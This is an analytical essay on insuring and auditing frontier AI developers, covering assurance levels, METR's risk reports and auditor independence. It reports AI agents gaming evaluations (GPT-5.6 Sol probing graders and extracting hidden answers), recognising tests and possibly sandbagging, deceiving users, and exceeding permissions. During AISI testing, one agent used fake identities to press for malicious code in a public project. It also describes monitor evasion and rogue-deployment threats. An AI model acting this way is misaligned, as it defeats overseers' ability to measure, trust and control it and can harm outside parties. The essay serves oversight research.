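The third measure would require insurers to state, for each kind of policy, whether it covers AI. Lloyd's announced a similar requirement for cyberattacks in July 2019, telling the insurers in its market that every policy would have to state whether it covered cyber losses. The requirement applied to some kinds of policy from January 2020 and to the last group from July 2021, two years after the announcement.

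The United States would probably need longer, because each state regulates its own insurers. CSIS wants the state regulators' association, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, to set a deadline. If the association agreed on one in 2027 and most states adopted it in 2028, ordinary one-year policies would all come up for renewal by the end of 2029.

Such a rule would lead to more exclusions at first, as a similar rule did for cyber insurance. A hospital that learned it had no AI cover could shop for some before it had a claim, which would help the specialist insurers grow. Regulators could also compile the answers into a national record of what businesses can't insure. No one has such a record now, and Congress would need one to decide how large a backstop should be.

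Frontier developers would benefit less, because they already know they can't buy enough cover. The main effect on them would be indirect. An insurer that learned how much it could lose if one popular model failed might refuse to add to that exposure or begin to question the model's developer closely.

If the three measures together halved the market's 20-year wait, catastrophe cover would arrive around January 2035. That would still be almost seven years after OpenAI's target and more than two years after the later Metaculus date. A mandate could take effect sooner, but its insurer would have no claims to learn from, so it would also need the incident reports.

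## What audits can show about catastrophic risk

An insurer with no past claims to learn from would have to judge developers mostly by inspecting them. Until such an insurer exists, an audit is one of the few ways outsiders can learn whether a developer's precautions work. But an audit can involve anything from reading a company's policies to trying to steal its models, and a good result on one kind of audit tells us little about how the company would do on the other.

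*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail what outside auditors could establish. Miles Brundage works for AVERI, an organisation that promotes such audits, and several of his co-authors work for groups that test or insure AI, so they have an interest in more auditing. Trout, Weil and Ball, who disagree about insurance and licensed verifiers, are also co-authors, but according to the paper, its authors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

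### Five things an auditor can examine

Auditing documents and governance requires the least technical access. The auditor reads the developer's safety policy, incident reports and records of decisions to release models, and interviews staff about whether they follow the policy. Suppose the policy requires the head of safety to approve every release. The auditor asks for the last six approvals and finds that two are dated after the model's release. If all six were in order, we would know that the developer followed its procedure, but the procedure might still let a dangerous model through.

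Specialists audit security by trying to break in. They need permission to attack the company's internal network, including the computers that hold its models' weights, because a developer that protects its public product well may still protect its trade secrets badly. Brundage and colleagues say that thieves have taken AI research from at least two frontier companies. If the specialists fail, ordinary criminals probably would too, but a foreign intelligence agency has more time and money, and could bribe an employee to carry the weights out on a USB stick.

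In an audit of dangerous capabilities, auditors test what a model could do for someone who wanted to cause harm. They need a version without safeguards, because refusals would hide what the model can do. For its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access to both the finished model and a version without guardrails. A low score shows that the auditors couldn't get dangerous help from the model with the methods and time they had. Someone with better tools might succeed later.

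Auditors assess a model's behaviour separately from its capabilities, because a model that can deceive its users might not do so. They look for cheating, lying and actions beyond the model's instructions. For this they need to read the reasoning the model writes while it works, and ideally the logs of how the developer's own staff use it. A clean result shows that the model behaved well in the situations the auditors examined.

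An auditor can also examine the developer's argument that its safeguards are good enough, which engineers call a safety case. Suppose a developer says that a filter stops 99 percent of requests for help with a pathogen, that its staff catch 90 percent of such requests, and that therefore only 1 in 1,000 gets through. This is correct if the two checks fail independently, but if the disguises that fool the filter also fool the staff, the figure could be as high as 1 in 100. To find out, the auditor needs the full argument, the evidence behind it and permission to repeat the tests. An argument that survives this scrutiny is better evidence than any single test result, but it covers only the threats that the developer thought of.

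### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. The levels don't measure safety, since an auditor could be very confident that a company is dangerous.

| Level | Time and access | Estimated cost | What auditors could detect | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to the model and a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; obvious failures of safeguards | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between policy and practice |
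| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some of the model's internals, logs and decision records; staff interviews | $1 million or more | Negligence; selective reporting of test results | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; all models and any process | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
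| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several teams, surprise inspections, tamper-evident records | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

The cost estimates are very rough guesses, but they are small compared with the cost of insurance. At the rates quoted to Trout, the premium for a $2 billion policy would be $120 million to $200 million, and a $1 million audit would cost less than 1 percent of that.

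Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 the best of existing practice and thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-year. They thought the two highest levels might become feasible in 2027 if people began investing heavily in them soon. The lack of these higher levels is a problem for anyone worried about a reckless developer, because auditors at the two lower levels still assume that the company isn't actively trying to deceive them.

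They also warn that an auditor can assess one system correctly and still misjudge the company. A developer might submit a well-guarded chatbot while its own engineers use a more capable model with fewer safeguards. A model that refuses a harmful request in conversation might carry it out as an agent if someone breaks the job into harmless-looking steps. They therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its records of computing use, where an unexplained gap could point to a secret training run.

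### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR tried something close to this in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. It examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. The report covers one danger, "rogue deployment", METR's term for a group of AI agents that run by themselves without anyone's knowledge or permission.

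METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the evidence on whether the agents were able to start a rogue deployment, whether they might try, and whether the companies would stop them. METR tested the agents' ability with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own systems. The agents could finish some software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, but they were much weaker at stealth, strategy and predicting what an opponent would do.

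To judge whether agents might try, METR collected cases of real misbehaviour from public reports, the companies and its own tests. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 25 cases that involved both deception and going beyond what the user had allowed. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled the monitoring or erased the logs, so routine checks could have caught every case. However, METR could only collect cases that somebody had noticed.

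To test one company's defences, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort, but planned the attacks in private notes that the software couldn't read. If it could have read them, it would have caught the researcher almost immediately. The most advanced models still had to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, so METR thought it would be very hard for them to do what its researcher had done.

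METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly could have started a small rogue deployment and might have had a motive to. It also concluded that they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company had made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected these limits to weaken within months.

This is more useful than a test score because it describes how bad one kind of accident could have been at a particular time. An underwriter could use it to decide which safeguards to demand. But the report covered only four companies and one route to disaster, and would not help her estimate the chance that terrorists use a model to make a pathogen. This kind of assessment also depends on models continuing to reason in words that people can read. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise for August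 to October 2026, which is sensible because METR expected its first conclusions to go out of date quickly.

### Three scores for one model

In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes half the time. The test has over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a full day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task the model hid code in its trial submissions to find out how METR would mark its work. In another it extracted hidden source code that revealed the answer.

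The result depended on how METR scored these attempts. Suppose a model solves four tasks out of ten honestly, cheats on three and fails three. It scores 40 percent if the tester counts cheating as failure, 70 percent if cheating counts as success, and 57 percent (four out of seven) if the tester excludes the tasks it cheated on. A time horizon magnifies such differences when the model cheats on the longest tasks, because there are few of them and they largely determine the estimate.

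| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate, 270 hours, is about 24 times the lowest, 11 hours. A 270-hour task takes a person almost seven working weeks, compared with a day and a half for an 11-hour task. A criminal would have to closely supervise a model that can only do 11-hour tasks, but might be able to leave one that can do 270-hour tasks to plan and carry out much of an attack. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The test had also reached its ceiling, because its tasks take at most a day and so poorly distinguish a model that can do a week's work from one that can do a month's.

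METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. It relied on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other test results that OpenAI had supplied. That approach is reasonable, but it makes the audit less independent because some of the evidence came from the company being audited.

OpenAI also had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions about risk based on private information. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

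### Models that recognise tests

METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the test it was in. A model that can tell a test from real work could behave well only during the test. It could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging.

Even without this problem, a clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. A model that misbehaves in 3 tasks out of 1,000 has a 5 percent chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row. If customers gave it a million tasks a day, it would misbehave about 3,000 times a day.

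Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 real task out of 100, but recognises 95 percent of tests and behaves perfectly in those. It would fail only 1 test in 2,000, so it would have about a 61 percent chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row. If it couldn't recognise tests, that chance would be about 1 in 23,000. Running more tests of the same kind helps only if the model fails to recognise some of them.

METR found the misbehaviour it saw partly reassuring, because OpenAI had caught much of it and told METR about it. METR reasoned that a company able to notice cheating would probably also notice an agent seeking power. METR added that it might worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, since the model could have learned to hide its misbehaviour. An auditor would need deep access to the company's internal systems to tell whether the model's behaviour had really improved.

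Twenty-five days after METR published this, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. METR's argument may still be right about the worst kinds of misbehaviour, but a company that is good at noticing what its agents have done can still fail to stop them in time.

### When the test causes the breach

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a breach of its own that month while comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks where an AI agent practises hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute tested seven models in 122 runs, with the internet connection open and the developers' cyber filters switched off, to find out what the models could do at their most capable.

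On July 28 the institute's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped all the runs within an hour. It later found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of the 122 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
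| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public open-source project. When the project's maintainer had doubts, the agent used fake identities to press for approval, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence that any of the agents had caused real harm, but says that several came close.

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about a fifth of its runs, but we shouldn't assume the same rate elsewhere. Most of the out-of-bounds actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Faulty instructions also led some agents to believe, wrongly, that they could solve the task only by going beyond its limits. Other agents went beyond the limits even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

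The institute disclosed its breach on August 4. Another tester reported similar incidents the same day, and some models compromised outside systems, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

These incidents support the case for testing, because they revealed behaviour that nobody had seen so clearly before. They also mean that a law requiring more tests could cause more accidents. The institute is adding tighter network controls and monitoring that can block an agent while it works. These changes will make tests safer, but evaluators who cut off internet access will learn less about what a model would do with it.

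Someone also has to bear the risk of the tests. A nonprofit with a few dozen staff couldn't pay the damages from a $2 billion accident. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors who fear lawsuits will refuse to test the most dangerous models, and they favour narrow legal protection for careful auditors. If a legislature grants this protection, it should make the developer or its insurer liable for the accident instead, or the victims could go uncompensated.

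### After the auditors leave

A developer can make an audit out of date without training a new model. Suppose an auditor approves a model in March. In April the developer lets the model use a web browser, and in June the developer switches to a cheaper filter. The auditor's report was accurate in March but no longer describes what customers are using. An AAL-2 audit takes months, so the developer might replace the model before the auditor finishes.

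Brundage and colleagues would have auditors examine slow-changing features, such as governance, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger another review, and software would continuously monitor the model that customers use. Each certificate would list the version and safeguards it covers, and would lapse or go back for review if either changed. An early tool called stampr-AI checks a model's "fingerprint" to detect whether a company has changed it, but there is no agreement yet on how large a change should cancel a certificate.

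There are too few auditors for frequent audits. The same paper estimates that probably only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI at the end of 2025. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, Apollo Research had 15 to 20, and the British institute had more than 100 technical staff. If continuous audits took 40 specialists for each of five leading developers, they would occupy 200 people, perhaps half the field or more.

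Many potential auditors have worked for AI developers and own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, but let others on the team own them if they disclose it. They also suggest training academics, who often already have the technical skills. Both ideas seem reasonable for the next year or two, but academics would need time to learn how a frontier company works.

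### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a client for income has a reason to be lenient with it, as the rating agencies did before 2008. Accounting rules often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees. A firm that audited only the five leading frontier developers would get an average of 20 percent of its fees from each, so it would need other clients to meet that standard.

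The best evidence on this comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). About half the factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors rechecked some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for being accurate.

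Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories broke the limit for particulates (fine soot and dust), when the true figure was 59 percent. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount relative to the differences between factories. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts.

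The researchers assigned factories at random, so we can be fairly confident that the new system caused the improvement. But they changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from central payment alone. Brundage and colleagues cite the trial as one of the few tests of a different way to pay auditors, but don't yet recommend a particular alternative for AI.

Much of the new system would work for AI. A regulator could collect fees from developers, assign auditors at random and have a second team repeat some of their tests. Repeating tests would work well for claims such as "the filter stopped 99 percent of these requests", but badly for a judgment that the remaining risk is acceptable, because no instrument can measure the chance of a catastrophe as one can measure a chimney's emissions. Random assignment also requires a pool of qualified auditors, which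 AI doesn't have yet.

METR avoids part of the problem by refusing payment for its risk assessments. METR's *Featured Research* says that companies give it access and let it use their models for free. METR still needs their goodwill, because a developer that disliked its findings could refuse to take part next time.

A lax certificate can be worse than useless. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009) compared websites that had a privacy seal from a company called TRUSTe with sites that didn't, using separate safety ratings based on tests for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy, and the difference remained among complex commercial sites alone. A competing seal, BBBOnline, had stricter requirements and seemed to go to better sites.

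Edelman didn't run an experiment, so his finding doesn't show that the seal made any site worse. More likely, dubious sites had the most to gain from looking respectable, and TRUSTe didn't check them carefully enough to keep them out. Voluntary verification of AI developers will likewise attract careful ones only if careless developers expect to fail the checks.

This danger is greater for small companies than for OpenAI or Google, whose customers already know them. It is also greater for certificates such as AIUC-1, which many little-known firms may want, and for a new frontier developer trying to win its first large customers.

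### How audits compare with insurance

Audits do nothing to compensate victims. If a developer with a perfect audit and $300 million of insurance causes $2 billion of damage, the victims depend on the developer's own funds for the other $1.7 billion. Suing the auditor wouldn't help much, because it might have charged $1 million for the audit and have few other assets.

A developer pays about the same fee for an audit whether its models turn out to be safe or dangerous, whereas an insurer can charge a more dangerous developer more. Auditors could supply the information needed to set such a premium, or a government fee that rises with the risk. But Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work best for ordinary losses from using AI, and less well for the deep uncertainties of developing frontier models. Even with better audits, insurers might not cover catastrophes.

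Audits can help most with prevention, and in one respect they do better than insurance. An insurer has no financial reason to study losses above its policy limit, but an auditor can study them because its fee doesn't depend on the size of the loss.

Finding a danger doesn't remove it. An insurer can refuse to renew a policy, but an auditor can usually only write a report, even if it works inside the company. For a failed audit to delay a release, a regulator would need the power to order the delay, or the developer would have to give that power to someone outside the company in a contract that others could enforce.

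As long as insurers aren't selling catastrophe cover, a legislature could require developers to set aside money as well as undergo audits. Anthropic could afford a $2 billion deposit, but a small start-up might have to buy a guarantee from a bank. The reserve would give victims money to claim, and the audits would bring in outside inspectors, which Trout says a cash requirement alone lacks. Neither requirement would make auditors pay for their mistakes, so the state would still have to choose the auditors, recheck their work and stop using those that missed problems others found.
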